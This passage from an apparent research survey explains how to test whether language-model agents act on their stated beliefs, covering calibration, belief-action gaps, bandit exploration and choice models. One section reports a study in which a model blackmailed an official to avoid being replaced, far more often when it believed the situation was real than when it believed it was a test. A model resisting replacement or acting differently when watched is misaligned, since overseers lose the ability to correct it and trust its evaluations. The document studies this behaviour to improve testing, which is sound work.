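| 0.75 to 1 | 80 / 10 / 10 | 20 / 20 / 60 |

Agent C defers more often at first and then less often, which is reasonable for an agent that defers when it is unsure. With d at 1 for "ill", 0.4 for "defer" and 0 for "healthy", its averages are 0.14, 0.36, 0.62 and 0.84. The smallest step is 0.22, so it passes. Agent D fails because its choices change and then return to where they started. An average that never falls can return to its starting value only if it stays constant throughout, which here would require all three actions to have the same d.

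Yamin and colleagues prove that the two tests together are as strong as tests of this kind can be. If a model passes both exactly, some perturbed utility maximiser with the stated beliefs would produce the same data, where the penalty is convex but not necessarily strictly convex. A stricter test would need an assumption about the model's goals or evidence from inside the model.

The two tests therefore cannot show whether an agent reports its beliefs honestly. Suppose an agent halves every probability before reporting it. The halved number carries the same information as the original and rises with it, so the agent passes both tests while understating every risk. An agent that diagnoses illness *less* often as its stated probability rises can also pass, because the search may select values of d that favour "healthy" for ill patients. Assuming that a correct diagnosis is better than a wrong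 one would exclude the second agent but not the first.

The tests also do not check whether the agent responds properly to the stakes. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) offered models one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 100 points, answering is worthwhile only if the model's confidence is at least 0.99, but the models abstained hardly more often than when the penalty was small.

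### Results from four medical tasks

Yamin and colleagues applied the tests to structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. The first two tasks used real patient or survey data, and the other two used probability models built by a paediatrician. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, GPT-5 with high reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout each assessed 200 cases per task, five times each. The researchers asked for the probability and the decision in separate conversations so that neither answer could influence the other.

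| Model | Average reduction in prediction error from knowing the decision | 95% interval | Tasks on which it clearly passed the monotonicity test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | −1.2 to 13.5% | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 1.3 to 8.5% | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | −4.8 to 15.1% | 3 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1 to 24.3% | 2 of 4 |

The sufficiency test measured how much a model's decision revealed about the truth beyond its stated probability, and all 16 pairs of model and task failed it. Rescaling the stated probabilities to match actual frequencies did not help. Most failures by the stronger models were small, but for DeepSeek R1 on heart disease, knowing the decision reduced the prediction error by 22 per cent.

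The improvement in prediction was clearly above zero in only eight of the 16 pairs. Part of the difference between the two measures may arise because each case was run five times. All five runs share one true answer, so a chance match between decision and truth can count five times. Yamin and colleagues kept the five runs together in the prediction comparison to guard against this, but they describe no such precaution for the other measure.

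Random variation in the reports could also cause failures. When the researchers repeated the same question, the stated probabilities had an average standard deviation of about 0.10. If a report is the model's belief plus noise, the decision will contain information about the belief that the report lacks, and the model will fail the test even though it is withholding nothing. Averaging the five reports for each case before running the test would show how much the noise contributes to the failures.

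Nine of the 16 pairs clearly passed the monotonicity test. Six, including all four on diabetes, had intervals that reached down to zero. Only Llama 4 Scout on fever clearly failed, with a score of just −0.011.

Yamin and colleagues also checked whether a model's stated probabilities for subgroups average to its stated probability for the whole group. Suppose a model estimates that 30 per cent of a group smoke, and that the risk of a disease is 50 per cent for smokers and 10 per cent for others. Its estimate of the overall risk should be 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 10 = 22 per cent. The models often broke this rule, usually by much more than a statistical model trained on the true probabilities did. Models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one. A stated probability can therefore help to explain a model's decision even if it is inconsistent with the model's other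 probabilities.

Smolin and Wilder's later experiment allows for noisy reports by treating the belief as a hidden number that each answer reflects imperfectly. Nine models assessed up to 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, finding the hidden enemy in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social-science experiments. For every case they answered 16 questions, some about probability and others about decisions or bets. Smolin and Wilder inferred the hidden number from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put two cases in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time. In the best models, a single stated probability had over 90 per cent of the above-chance predictive power of all the other answers combined. It was much less predictive in the weaker models.

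A simple formula that computes a risk score and triggers action when the score passes a threshold would also do well on this measure. This is the thermometer problem again. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

A model's answer also depends on which run the developer questions. Smolin and Wilder had two of the models reason about each case five times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each round of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a case depended on which round of reasoning came before. A fresh copy of a coding agent may therefore give a different probability from the one that guided the original agent's command. To find out what the agent believed, the developer should question a copy of the run from just before the command, including its reasoning up to that point.

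## Checking whether the agent acts on what it believes

Suppose a developer questions a copy of the coding agent and learns that the agent put the chance of a link at 0.01 just before it deleted the folder. Whether it acted on that belief also depends on how much it thought it could lose. Deleting was its best choice if it valued the originals at 100 points, but a mistake if it valued them at 1,000. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates both an agent's beliefs and its values, then calculates how far its action falls short of the best choice given both.

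### Splitting regret by the agent's own beliefs

The method uses three averages. All of them use the agent's own belief b(s) that the state is s, and its own value v(s, a) for taking action a in that state:

- K is the average value for someone who learns the state before choosing: K = Σ b(s) × maxₐ v(s, a)
- B is the value of the best single action for someone who has only the belief: B = maxₐ Σ b(s) × v(s, a)
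- A is the value of the action the agent actually took, a*: A = Σ b(s) × v(s, a*)

The agent's expected regret is K − A. Adding and subtracting B splits it into two parts:

K − A = (K − B) + (B − A)

K − B is the value of knowing the state, and B − A is the belief-action gap. Neither can be negative. K is at least B because someone who knows the state can always ignore it and take the best single action. B is at least A because no action can be worth more than the best one.

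In the cleanup example, an agent that has a belief of 0.01 and deletes has K = 9.9, B = 7.9 and A = −0.1. Because its belief is correct, the split is the same as in the earlier regret formula, with 2.0 for knowing the state and 8.0 for the belief-action gap.

The two formulas can differ when the belief is wrong. The earlier one used the true probabilities, so the agent that believed the probability was 0.001 but inspected anyway had a gap of −8.0. Okcu and colleagues' version uses the agent's own belief, by which it gave up 8.99 − 7.99 = 1.0, so it measures only whether the agent acted consistently with that belief.

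### A grid world with a key and a door

Okcu and colleagues applied the method to gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. The model had to cross a 9-by-9 grid, picking up a key to open a door on the way to the goal. At each step it received a text map of the whole grid and moved one square. The researchers recorded 200 runs containing 3,194 decisions in total.

They used probes to read from the model's activations its position, whether it had the key and whether it had opened the door. To estimate the model's values, they gave each state the score that best accounted for the model's moves, assuming that it usually but not always moves towards higher scores. They did this separately for moves the model made after reasoning and moves they forced it to make without reasoning.

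| Average per decision | Without reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the state | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Spread of the decoded belief (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |

Reasoning reduced the belief-action gap by 43 per cent, but the decoded belief became vaguer. In states the probe had not been trained on, its best guess of the model's position was right 34.8 per cent of the time before reasoning and 13.1 per cent after. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can bring actions closer to beliefs without making the beliefs more precise.

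Part of the reduction may come from the measurement. The model has the whole map in its prompt, so the vagueness may come from the probe rather than the model. In 15 test states, the model always answered correctly when asked whether a neighbouring square was a wall, while the probes made mistakes. A vague belief also automatically shrinks the gap, because no move looks much better than another to an agent that thinks it could be anywhere. Recalculating the gap with the true position would show how much this matters.

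The estimated values are also weak predictors of the agent's moves. They predicted 29.2 per cent of held-out moves without reasoning and 45.2 per cent after it, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. The researchers fitted the values separately for the two conditions, so the two columns are not on the same scale. One small model on one map is also a narrow basis for conclusions about other agents.

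A control experiment gives better evidence that the model left information unused. In a separate grid with four rooms, a readout of the activations predicted the model's own moves 45.4 per cent of the time. The same kind of readout, when trained to predict the best move, did so 96.0 per cent of the time. The activations therefore held enough information to find the best move, though the readout may have worked out part of the answer itself. In three failures the researchers selected, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction but moved that way anyway.

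Okcu and colleagues also studied when the model makes its choice. They interrupted its reasoning at up to 80 points per decision and made it choose a move immediately. Over 1,276 decisions, the choice stopped changing at a median of 49 per cent of the way through the reasoning. When the model also announced a decision in its reasoning, the announcement nearly always came later, by a median of 523 tokens (words or parts of words). A developer who treats the announcement as the moment of decision will therefore usually place that moment too late.

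New beliefs explained few of the model's changes of mind. The researchers repeatedly asked it six questions about the grid, and an answer switched between right and wrong in only 14 of the 682 changes. But the written reasoning affected the choice. When the researchers inserted a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct, the model always switched if its eventual choice had a probability below 0.7 at that point, and it still switched 62.5 per cent of the time when the probability was 0.95 or above. A neutral sentence changed the choice in 9.6 per cent of cases.

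### Strategic games

The grid-world agent could read every relevant fact off its map, but an agent playing against an opponent has to infer something hidden. It can fail either when it forms a belief from what it observes or when it acts on that belief. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tested both steps in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*

In their simplest game, the model and its opponent simultaneously choose A or B each round. The prompt lists the pay-offs and all earlier moves. The opponent picks A with a fixed probability, which the model has to infer. Probes recovered this probability more accurately than the models stated it. But accuracy fell when an inference took several steps, and the models responded less to new evidence as a game went on. By round 10, changes in their decoded beliefs correlated less than half as strongly with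 the changes Bayes' rule requires as they had at the start.

Sobotka and colleagues tested whether the model acts on its beliefs by working out the best reply to each decoded belief and comparing its expected pay-off with that of the model's own play. The best reply did better in about 95 per cent of games. Llama 3.1 70B's play was only 34.4 per cent of the way from random play to the best possible play. Replying optimally to its decoded beliefs would have closed 96.2 per cent of the remaining gap.

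The 95 per cent figure exaggerates the problem, because a game counts even if the model gave the worse action only a small probability. The 34.4 per cent figure is more informative, but it also includes errors unrelated to beliefs about the opponent. Because the pay-offs were random, one action is better in half of these games whatever the opponent does, and a model that picks the other action has misused the pay-offs.

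Part of the loss came from Llama 3.1 70B's bias towards the letter A, even when A was listed second. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt reduced this bias and changed the models' choices considerably, but did not consistently raise their pay-offs. Telling an agent what it already believes may therefore not be enough to fix its decisions.

Newer models did better. GPT-5.4 mini could have raised its expected pay-off by acting on its own stated beliefs in only 8.5 per cent of two-action games, but in 28.1 per cent of three-action games. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned before answering, mostly did not favour any letter.

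### The knowing-doing gap in bandit problems

Researchers often call a failure to act on available knowledge the *knowing-doing gap*, and Deb and Krishnan designed STOCKTAKE to measure how much value agents lose because of it. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025), a well-known early study of the gap, uses a *bandit problem*, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards and has to balance trying new ones against repeating good ones. A standard solution, called UCB, scores each option by adding its average reward so far to a bonus that is larger the less often the player has tried it. The player then takes the highest-scoring option.

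The researchers told Gemma 2 27B to write out this method, calculate the scores and act on them. The model identified the right option in its calculations 87 per cent of the time. In those cases, it took that option only 21 per cent of the time, and 58 per cent of the time (64 per cent in the paper's introduction) it made the "greedy" choice, the best-scoring option among those it had already tried. By this definition, a greedy choice is wrong only when the best-scoring option overall is one the agent hasn't tried, so the typical error was failing to try something new. When the researchers made the agent try every option once at the start, it performed almost as well as UCB.

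*PaperGuide* (2026) repeated this test with 7-billion-parameter models. When its reasoning was correct, the base model acted on it 41.6 per cent of the time, and a version trained as a paper-reading agent did so 50.3 per cent of the time. Both reasoned correctly in fewer than one step in five, so these percentages cover only a small part of their behaviour.

*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) suggests that models may know the right policy but be unable to choose at random in the proportions it requires. This could explain failures in games that reward unpredictability, but not the result for Gemma 2, because UCB involves no random choice once the scores differ. Adding randomness from outside may not help much. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) found that raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, mainly changed how the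 model's behaviour looked and left its underlying strategy in place.

Other failures to explore are not gaps between belief and action. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents had 50 rounds to delegate work to one of two peers. They usually committed to one within the first few rounds, and in many runs it was the worse one. An agent that has hardly tried the better peer has no correct belief to act on. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), reasoning models mentioned exploration in 92 per cent of their reasoning traces, but those that expressed a stronger intention to explore did not make rarer or more novel choices. The paper's explanation is that the models act on the intention but are bad at exploring.

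### Misreading the stated decision

Some reported mismatches come from misreading what the agent decided. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had language models play Texas Hold'em poker and compared the decision in each model's reasoning with the move it made. One method of finding the decision used a program to search the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" and take the last match. Another had the model write its decision on a separate, labelled line.

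| Model | Mismatch, searching for phrases | Mismatch, reading the labelled line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 1.8% |

The phrase search went wrong because a player thinking aloud mentions moves it will not make. A coding agent's reasoning might likewise end with "inspecting is safer, although I could just delete it", and a program that took the last match would record a decision to delete. The search also found no decision in 49 per cent of Haiku's responses and 24 per cent of Flash-Lite's.

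A developer can avoid this error by asking the agent to state its decision on one line in a fixed format, comparing that line with the command the agent ran, and reading a sample of the mismatches by hand. The number of responses that lack the line also matters. DeepSeek-Reasoner's mismatch rate was 1.4 per cent, but it wrote the line in only 62 per cent of responses. Because the line comes just before the command, agreement between them does not show that the decision followed from the agent's beliefs.

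Wang tested that earlier step by asking Haiku to write down its estimated chance of winning, the chance it needed to justify calling, and a simple rule for comparing them. In one hand it estimated a 42 per cent chance and needed 16.7 per cent. Under the rule it had just restated, it should have raised, but it called, citing the hand's "marginal strength". Haiku broke the rule in 13.9 per cent of decisions, and 99.5 per cent of the violations were on the cautious side. Instructing it to apply the rule mechanically cut the rate to 6.8 per cent.

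These violations are inconsistencies, but they may not be poker mistakes. The rule is rough and leaves out much of what a good player considers, and Haiku may have restated it without believing that it gave the best move.

### Deciding whether to use a tool

Reasoning can nearly close the gap between belief and action when a task requires a tool, but not when the model should do without one. In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 1,076 tasks, some of which required external tools such as a weather service. Models only listed the tools they would need in one condition, and did the tasks as usual in the other. For tasks where a model listed the right tools, or correctly listed none, the table shows how often it acted wrongly when doing the task. These rates are calculated from the published results.

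| Model | Tasks that require tools | Tasks that require none |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, without reasoning | 45% | 22% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 4% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, without reasoning | 11% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 6% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 41% |

Li and colleagues take the share of tasks in which a model judged the tools correctly but acted wrongly, and subtract the share in which it misjudged them but acted correctly. On tasks that require tools, this difference fell from 42.58 percentage points for Qwen3-235B without reasoning to 1.96 with it. Reasoning is not always enough. DeepSeek-R1, which also reasons, still acted wrongly in 47 per cent of the cases it had judged correctly.

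On tasks that required no tools, the models often correctly judged that they needed none but called one anyway. The 22 per cent for Qwen3-235B without reasoning rests on only 32 tasks, because it nearly always judged that it needed a tool. On tasks that only partly required tools, GPT-5 listed the right tools 82 per cent of the time, but acted wrongly in 90 per cent of those cases.

Calling an unnecessary tool is weaker evidence of a belief-action gap than failing to call a necessary one. The benchmark counts the unnecessary call as an error, but an agent that believes a tool is unnecessary may still call it to check its answer, or because it sees no harm in an extra call.

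### Whether the agent thinks it is being tested

An agent's belief about whether its situation is real can change the value of every action. For example, deleting a folder destroys someone's work if the folder is real, but does no harm if a tester made it for a test.

In June 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* put models in simulated companies where they could blackmail an official to avoid being replaced. In one version, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to assess, before acting, whether it was in a test. According to thezvi's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, the model blackmailed the official in 55 per cent of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it concluded that it was in a test.

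We would expect this if the model's belief guided its behaviour, but the researchers did not control which conclusion it reached. The model may have called the situation real because it was already inclined to act, much as the grid-world model settled on a move before announcing it. A better experiment would vary only the clues that the situation is a test and compare the results.

The difference can also make an average across test runs misleading. If a model with these two rates believed that a quarter of its test runs were real, it would resort to blackmail in about 19 per cent of all runs. The rate in deployment could be much higher, because a deployed agent may nearly always think its situation is real.

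An agent can also suspect a test without saying so. In a 2026 follow-up on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic found signs of such awareness in some runs. It took its main case studies from runs where the model did not mention being tested, but warned that this does not rule out subtler awareness. Case studies selected this way also cannot show how often a model's behaviour depends on the belief. A developer who tests a coding agent on a disposable project full of links has the same problem, and should make the project look ordinary.

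### An order for diagnosis

A developer who is investigating a bad choice should check the agent's belief first, then its values, and only then the step to action. A mistake about either of the first two can look like a belief-action gap when there is none. For the agent that deleted the folder, the checks would be:

1. Belief. Question a copy of the run from just before the command. If it puts the chance of a link at 0.001, and its answer holds up when the developer rewords the question, a false belief is enough to explain the deletion.
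2. Value. If it answers 0.01, tell another copy that the folder certainly links to the originals. A copy that still deletes may not mind losing them. If it stops, vary the stated loss to find out how much it minds.
3. Action. If both belief and value favour inspecting, give a fresh copy the finished comparison: deleting is worth −0.1 and inspecting 7.9. If it now inspects, the original agent probably failed to combine its belief and values correctly. If it writes "inspect" on a labelled line and then deletes, the fault is in carrying out the decision.

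## Fitting models of random error and limited attention

A developer can find the cause of one bad choice without learning how often the agent will repeat it. An agent run a hundred times on the same folder might delete it in 73 runs and inspect it in 27. It may be comparing its options imprecisely, misreading the folder, or judging that a careful look is not worth the effort. Economists and psychologists have a standard model for each explanation. All three models can produce the same 73 per cent deletion rate, but their predictions differ when mistakes become more serious or links become rarer.

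### Three models of error

In *softmax choice*, the agent compares its options imprecisely, so it takes better options more often but not always:

P(a) = exp(β × EU(a)) / Σ exp(β × EU(b))

The sum runs over all the options b, and β is the *sharpness*. At β = 0 the agent picks at random, and when β is large it almost always picks the best option. In the cleanup example, an agent that puts the chance of a link at 0.001 values deleting at 8.99, inspecting at 7.99 and doing nothing at 0. It deletes about 73 per cent of the time at β = 1 and 99 per cent at β = 5.

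The same formula follows from a *random utility* model, in which the agent adds a random amount to the value of each option and chooses the option with the highest total. The match is exact if the random amounts are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. Softmax also belongs to the class of perturbed utility maximisers described earlier.

Softmax makes mistakes that lose many points very rare. If the agent believes the folder has a 0.01 chance of being a link, deleting is worth 8 points less than inspecting, so with a sharpness of 1 it deletes about once in 3,000 runs. If it knows the folder is a link, it practically never deletes.

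In a *fixed-noise* model, the agent misreads the state at a constant rate and then acts sensibly on what it thinks it saw. For example, an agent that mistakes 27 per cent of links for ordinary folders may delete those links whether they lead to a scratch file or the only copy of a project.

In *rational inattention*, the agent decides how carefully to look. The economist Christopher Sims introduced the idea, and Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, applied it to choices among separate options. The agent pays λ for each unit of information, and since it has no reason to pay for information that won't affect its action, we can write its problem in terms of actions alone:

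maximise Σ μ(s) P(a | s) v(s, a) − λI, where I = Σ μ(s) P(a | s) ln[P(a | s) / p(a)]

Here μ(s) is the probability the agent assigns to state s before looking, v(s, a) is the pay-off, and p(a) is how often the agent takes action a overall. I is the *mutual information* between state and action. It is zero if the agent behaves the same way in every state, because the agent then needs no information about the state.

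To solve the problem, take one state and imagine moving a little probability from one action to another. At the best policy no such move can help, so v(s, a) − λ ln[P(a | s) / p(a)] must be equal for all the actions the agent uses. (The small changes this causes in p(a) cancel out.) Rearranging gives:

P(a | s) = p(a) exp(v(s, a)/λ) / Σ p(b) exp(v(s, b)/λ)

This is softmax with a sharpness of 1/λ, except that p(a), the agent's default habit, weights each option. The habit comes from the agent's own behaviour, since p(a) must equal how often the agent takes action a. An option that is too rarely worth taking gets a weight of zero, and the agent never chooses it. As Wang (2026) notes in *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model*, rational inattention therefore offers a theory of where consideration sets come from.

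### Changing the stakes and the odds

A simple matching task can distinguish the three models. There are two states and two buttons, and the agent gets 1 point for pressing the button that matches the state and nothing otherwise. The softmax agent knows the state but chooses imprecisely, with a sharpness of 1. The fixed-noise agent misreads the state 27 per cent of the time. The inattentive agent loses 1 point for each unit of information it acquires. When the states are equally common, each agent is right 73 per cent of the time.

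The inattentive agent arrives at 73 per cent by weighing accuracy against the information it requires. Guessing earns 0.5 on average. Learning the state for certain earns 1 but takes ln 2, or 0.69, units of information, for a net 0.31. The agent does best with a partial look, which takes 0.11 units and makes it right 73 per cent of the time, for a net 0.62.

The table shows how often each agent is right after a change in the stakes or the odds. It includes two fixed-noise agents because an agent that knows it sometimes misreads the state may also take the odds into account.

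| Task | Softmax | Fixed noise, ignores the odds | Fixed noise, uses the odds | Rational inattention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal odds, pays 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Equal odds, pays 2 | 88% | 73% | 73% | 88% |
| 80/20 odds, pays 1: common state | 73% | 73% | 100% | 100% |
| 80/20 odds, pays 1: rare state | 73% | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| 80/20 odds, pays 2: common state | 88% | 73% | 100% | 98% |
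| 80/20 odds, pays 2: rare state | 88% | 73% | 0% | 47% |

Doubling the stakes at equal odds raises accuracy to 88 per cent under softmax and rational inattention but does not change it under fixed noise. Softmax and rational inattention make different predictions when the odds change. When one state occurs 80 per cent of the time, the inattentive agent can earn 0.8 on average without looking, and looking would not improve its choices enough to justify the effort. It therefore always presses the button that is correct in the common state, and is always wrong in the rare one. The agent stops looking once the common state's probability exceeds 73 per cent.

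Changing only the odds would not distinguish the inattentive agent from a fixed-noise agent that uses the odds. When the fixed-noise agent reads the state as the rare one, there is still only a 40 per cent chance that it is, so it also presses the common button every time. Doubling the stakes as well makes the inattentive agent start looking again, while the fixed-noise agent does not change its behaviour. A tester therefore needs to vary both the odds and the stakes, preferably together.

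This difference affects how to reduce the cleanup agent's errors. If the errors follow softmax or rational inattention, a warning that the originals are irreplaceable should make the agent more careful. If the agent misreads listings at a fixed rate, the warning will not improve its reading, and it needs a tool that marks links.

There is little direct evidence on how language models respond to stakes. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), a pilot study of 18 runs, used play-money incentives, and accuracy rose only from 79.1 to 81.5 per cent, which could be chance. The models described earlier hardly abstained more often when a wrong answer lost them 100 points. Both results look like fixed noise. But the experimenters only told the models about the stakes, and a model that gives no weight to imaginary points would behave the same way. A tester should first check that the model responds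 to the stakes at all, for example by offering different rewards for two equally easy tasks.

Dean and Neligh (2023), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, found that subjects adjusted their attention in response to incentives, but not as a model with an attention cost proportional to mutual information predicts. A more flexible cost function fitted better, partly because it allowed some states to be harder to learn about than others.

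The mutual-information cost is also doubtful for an agent that learns by running commands. Finding out for certain whether a folder is a link takes 0.69 units of information if links and copies are equally common, but only 0.008 if one folder in a thousand is a link. The formula therefore makes the penalty for inspecting almost 90 times smaller when links are rare, although the agent has to run the same command either way. In the cleanup example, inspecting lowers the pay-off by 2 points however common links are, so a model with a fixed penalty is more natural to fit.

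To estimate what an agent values separately from the effort it needs to get information, a tester has to vary one thing that changes the pay-offs and another that changes only that effort. Wang proves that the two can be estimated separately for a broad class of choices and applies the method to Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks. According to the fitted model, workers took 2.6 per cent of the tasks but would have taken 12.9 per cent if they had known exactly what each involved. An observer who ignored the effort of finding out would have concluded that they disliked the work. For a coding agent, the tester could vary the stated loss and, separately, the number of commands needed to find out where a folder leads.

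### Adding a duplicate option

Suppose the matching task gains a third button that does exactly what the wrong button does. Under softmax, the right button's share falls from 73 to 58 per cent, because every option gets its own share and the ratio between two options' probabilities does not depend on what else is available, a property called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Under rational inattention, the right button stays at 73 per cent and the two wrong buttons split the other 27, since the agent has no reason to distinguish between them. A fixed-noise agent also chooses the right button 73 per cent of the time.

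The inattentive agent's response depends on it knowing what each button does. Engh's *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics* extends the model to agents that also need attention to identify their options. If they need attention only for that, they favour whatever is most common on the menu, and the duplicate again lowers the right button's share to 58 per cent.

Several groups have run this test on decision models, which are small models that read a request and a list of options and return a probability for each option. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) tested a commercial one called Jev on 547 items where it had given substantial probability to both the right answer and a wrong one, adding a paraphrase of the wrong answer as an extra option. The right answer's average probability fell from 0.656 to 0.640,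 whereas softmax with fixed utilities predicts about 0.49. This small drop is close to what we would expect from an agent that recognises duplicates. But such an agent would also divide the wrong answers' combined probability evenly between them, and Jev gave the paraphrase only about a third of it.

Jev's odds also shifted when Rajput and colleagues added options unrelated to the question. Kev-4B, a model that scores each option separately, came close to the softmax prediction on both tests. So which choice model fits may depend on whether the system reads its options together or one at a time.

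*Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (Ahmmed and Tuhin, 2026) found a much larger effect in another model, Laya-421M. Adding five paraphrases of a wrong option cut the model's accuracy from 88 to 56 per cent. In one case, a bank customer asked about a credit card's interest rate, and adding paraphrases of "find a cash machine" lowered the right answer's probability from 0.91 to 0.17.

Softmax explains only part of that drop, since five exact copies, each with the original's score, would have lowered the right answer's probability only to 0.79 and left it in first place. Ahmmed and Tuhin attribute the rest to Laya processing all the options together, which lets the paraphrases change every option's score. In 32 of 100 cases that Laya originally answered correctly, a paraphrase scored higher than the right answer even before the softmax step.

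A coding agent often faces near-duplicate options, because several commands can usually delete the same folder. If its choices follow softmax with a sharpness of 1, thinking of a second delete command raises its chance of deleting the folder from 73 to 84 per cent.

### Output sampling as random utility

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and then draws one at random:

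P(i) = exp(uᵢ/T) / Σ exp(uⱼ/T)

Here uᵢ is the logit of token i and T is the temperature. Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that this is exactly a random utility model, with the logits as utilities and the temperature as the scale of the noise. Economists must estimate people's utilities from their choices, but anyone with a model's files can read its logits directly.

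Any set of positive probabilities fits the logit model exactly if we use their logarithms as utilities, so choices from a single menu can't contradict it. The logit model is testable only if we require each option to keep the same utility when the menu changes. A language model computes its logits from the whole prompt, so adding or moving an option can change all of them.

Buchanan and Foster tested this with twelve models choosing among investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and risk. All twelve were risk-averse, ranked the portfolios consistently, and almost never chose one that was worse in both respects. But moving a portfolio to another place on the menu, or adding a clearly worse third one, could change how strongly they preferred one portfolio to another. The order of preference seldom changed, so the instability affected choices only when two options were nearly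 equal. In the cleanup example, the options would be nearly equal when the agent's belief is close to 0.002.

The models in that study answered with a single token, without reasoning. An agent that reasons first samples each word of its reasoning at random, and the logits of its final command depend on those words. The temperature therefore no longer sets the sharpness of its choice in any simple way.

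Huang, Xia and Kong (2026), in *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response*, measured how temperature affects sharpness. They told GPT-4o-mini what mix of red and blue balls each of two boxes held, how likely each box was, and the colour of a ball drawn from one of them. The model had to say which box it was. They ran 400 versions of the problem 20 times each and fitted:

P(left box) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2β(2p − 1)))

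where p is the correct probability that the ball came from the left box. The last column shows how often the fitted model picks the left box when it is only slightly more likely than the right one.

| Temperature | Fitted sharpness β | P(left box) when p = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | close to infinite | 100% |
| 0.5 | 13.25 | 93% |
| 1.0 | 8.93 | 86% |

Choices became more random as the temperature rose, as the theory predicts. Doubling the temperature lowered the sharpness by only a third. If the logits were proportional to expected pay-off, it would have halved the sharpness, from 13.25 to about 6.6. Huang and colleagues assume this proportionality when they equate sharpness with inverse temperature, but their own estimates are evidence against it.

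They also added a mirror image of every observation, with left and right swapped. That forces the fitted curve through 50 per cent at p = 0.5, so the fit cannot reveal a preference for one box.

### Choices that no random utility model can explain

An agent whose choices don't follow softmax may still have random utilities of another kind. The most general version assumes only that the agent draws a complete ranking of the options at random and takes the highest-ranked one available. The rankings can have any probabilities, but under this model adding an option can never make another option more likely to be chosen.

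*Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* (Chang, Saito and Zhu, 2026) tests this version on GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Each model chose 2,000 times from each of 8,807 menus of Apple Watches, with the order shuffled. The menus were drawn from 18 watches and included every pair, every set of three and a sample of the larger sets. Eighteen watches can be ranked in about 6.4 quadrillion ways. Older methods did not finish the calculation within 24 hours, while the new method took about two minutes.

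| Model | Distance from the nearest random utility model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 13.390 | 11.942 to 14.836 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7.221 | 5.453 to 8.988 |

The test rejected random utility for both models. With over 17 million answers from each, it could detect very small departures, so the rejection alone does not show that the theory is a poor approximation. The distances combine the misfit over thousands of menus and have no natural unit, so they are useful only for comparing the two models. GPT-6 Luna is further from random utility, but the difference is significant only at the 10 per cent level.

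Chang and colleagues do not identify the cause, but limited attention is one possibility. Suppose an agent always picks the best of the first three watches listed. With only three watches, it never picks the second-best. If a fourth watch, worse than the others, is added and the list is shuffled, the best watch comes last a quarter of the time, and the agent then picks the second-best. Adding a poor option has made another option more likely to be chosen, which cannot happen in a random utility model. Comparing the models' choices from pairs and threes with their choices from longer menus could show whether this happens.

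### Fitted goals and self-reported goals

Researchers also use softmax to work out what an agent wants. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, returned to the four medical tasks on which they had compared models' stated probabilities with their decisions. This time they estimated how bad each model considered each kind of mistake. If p is the model's stated probability of illness, the expected costs of its three options are:

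- diagnosing illness: (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm
- diagnosing health: p × cost of a missed illness
- deferring: a fixed cost

They found the costs that best explained each model's decisions under softmax. Only the ratios between the three costs are meaningful, because doubling all the costs and halving the sharpness gives the same choice probabilities. They also asked each model which costs it used. The table shows how often each model's decision was the best one according to each set of costs.

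| Model | Fitted costs | Costs the model reported for the task | Costs it reported for a specific case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82% | 24% | 28% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 73% | 41% | 32% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | 55% | 60% |

The fitted penalties for errors described the decisions better than the penalties the models stated, by a wide margin for every model except Llama. The stated penalties usually exaggerated how much worse a missed illness was than a false alarm. A developer should therefore not rely on an agent's own account of its priorities.

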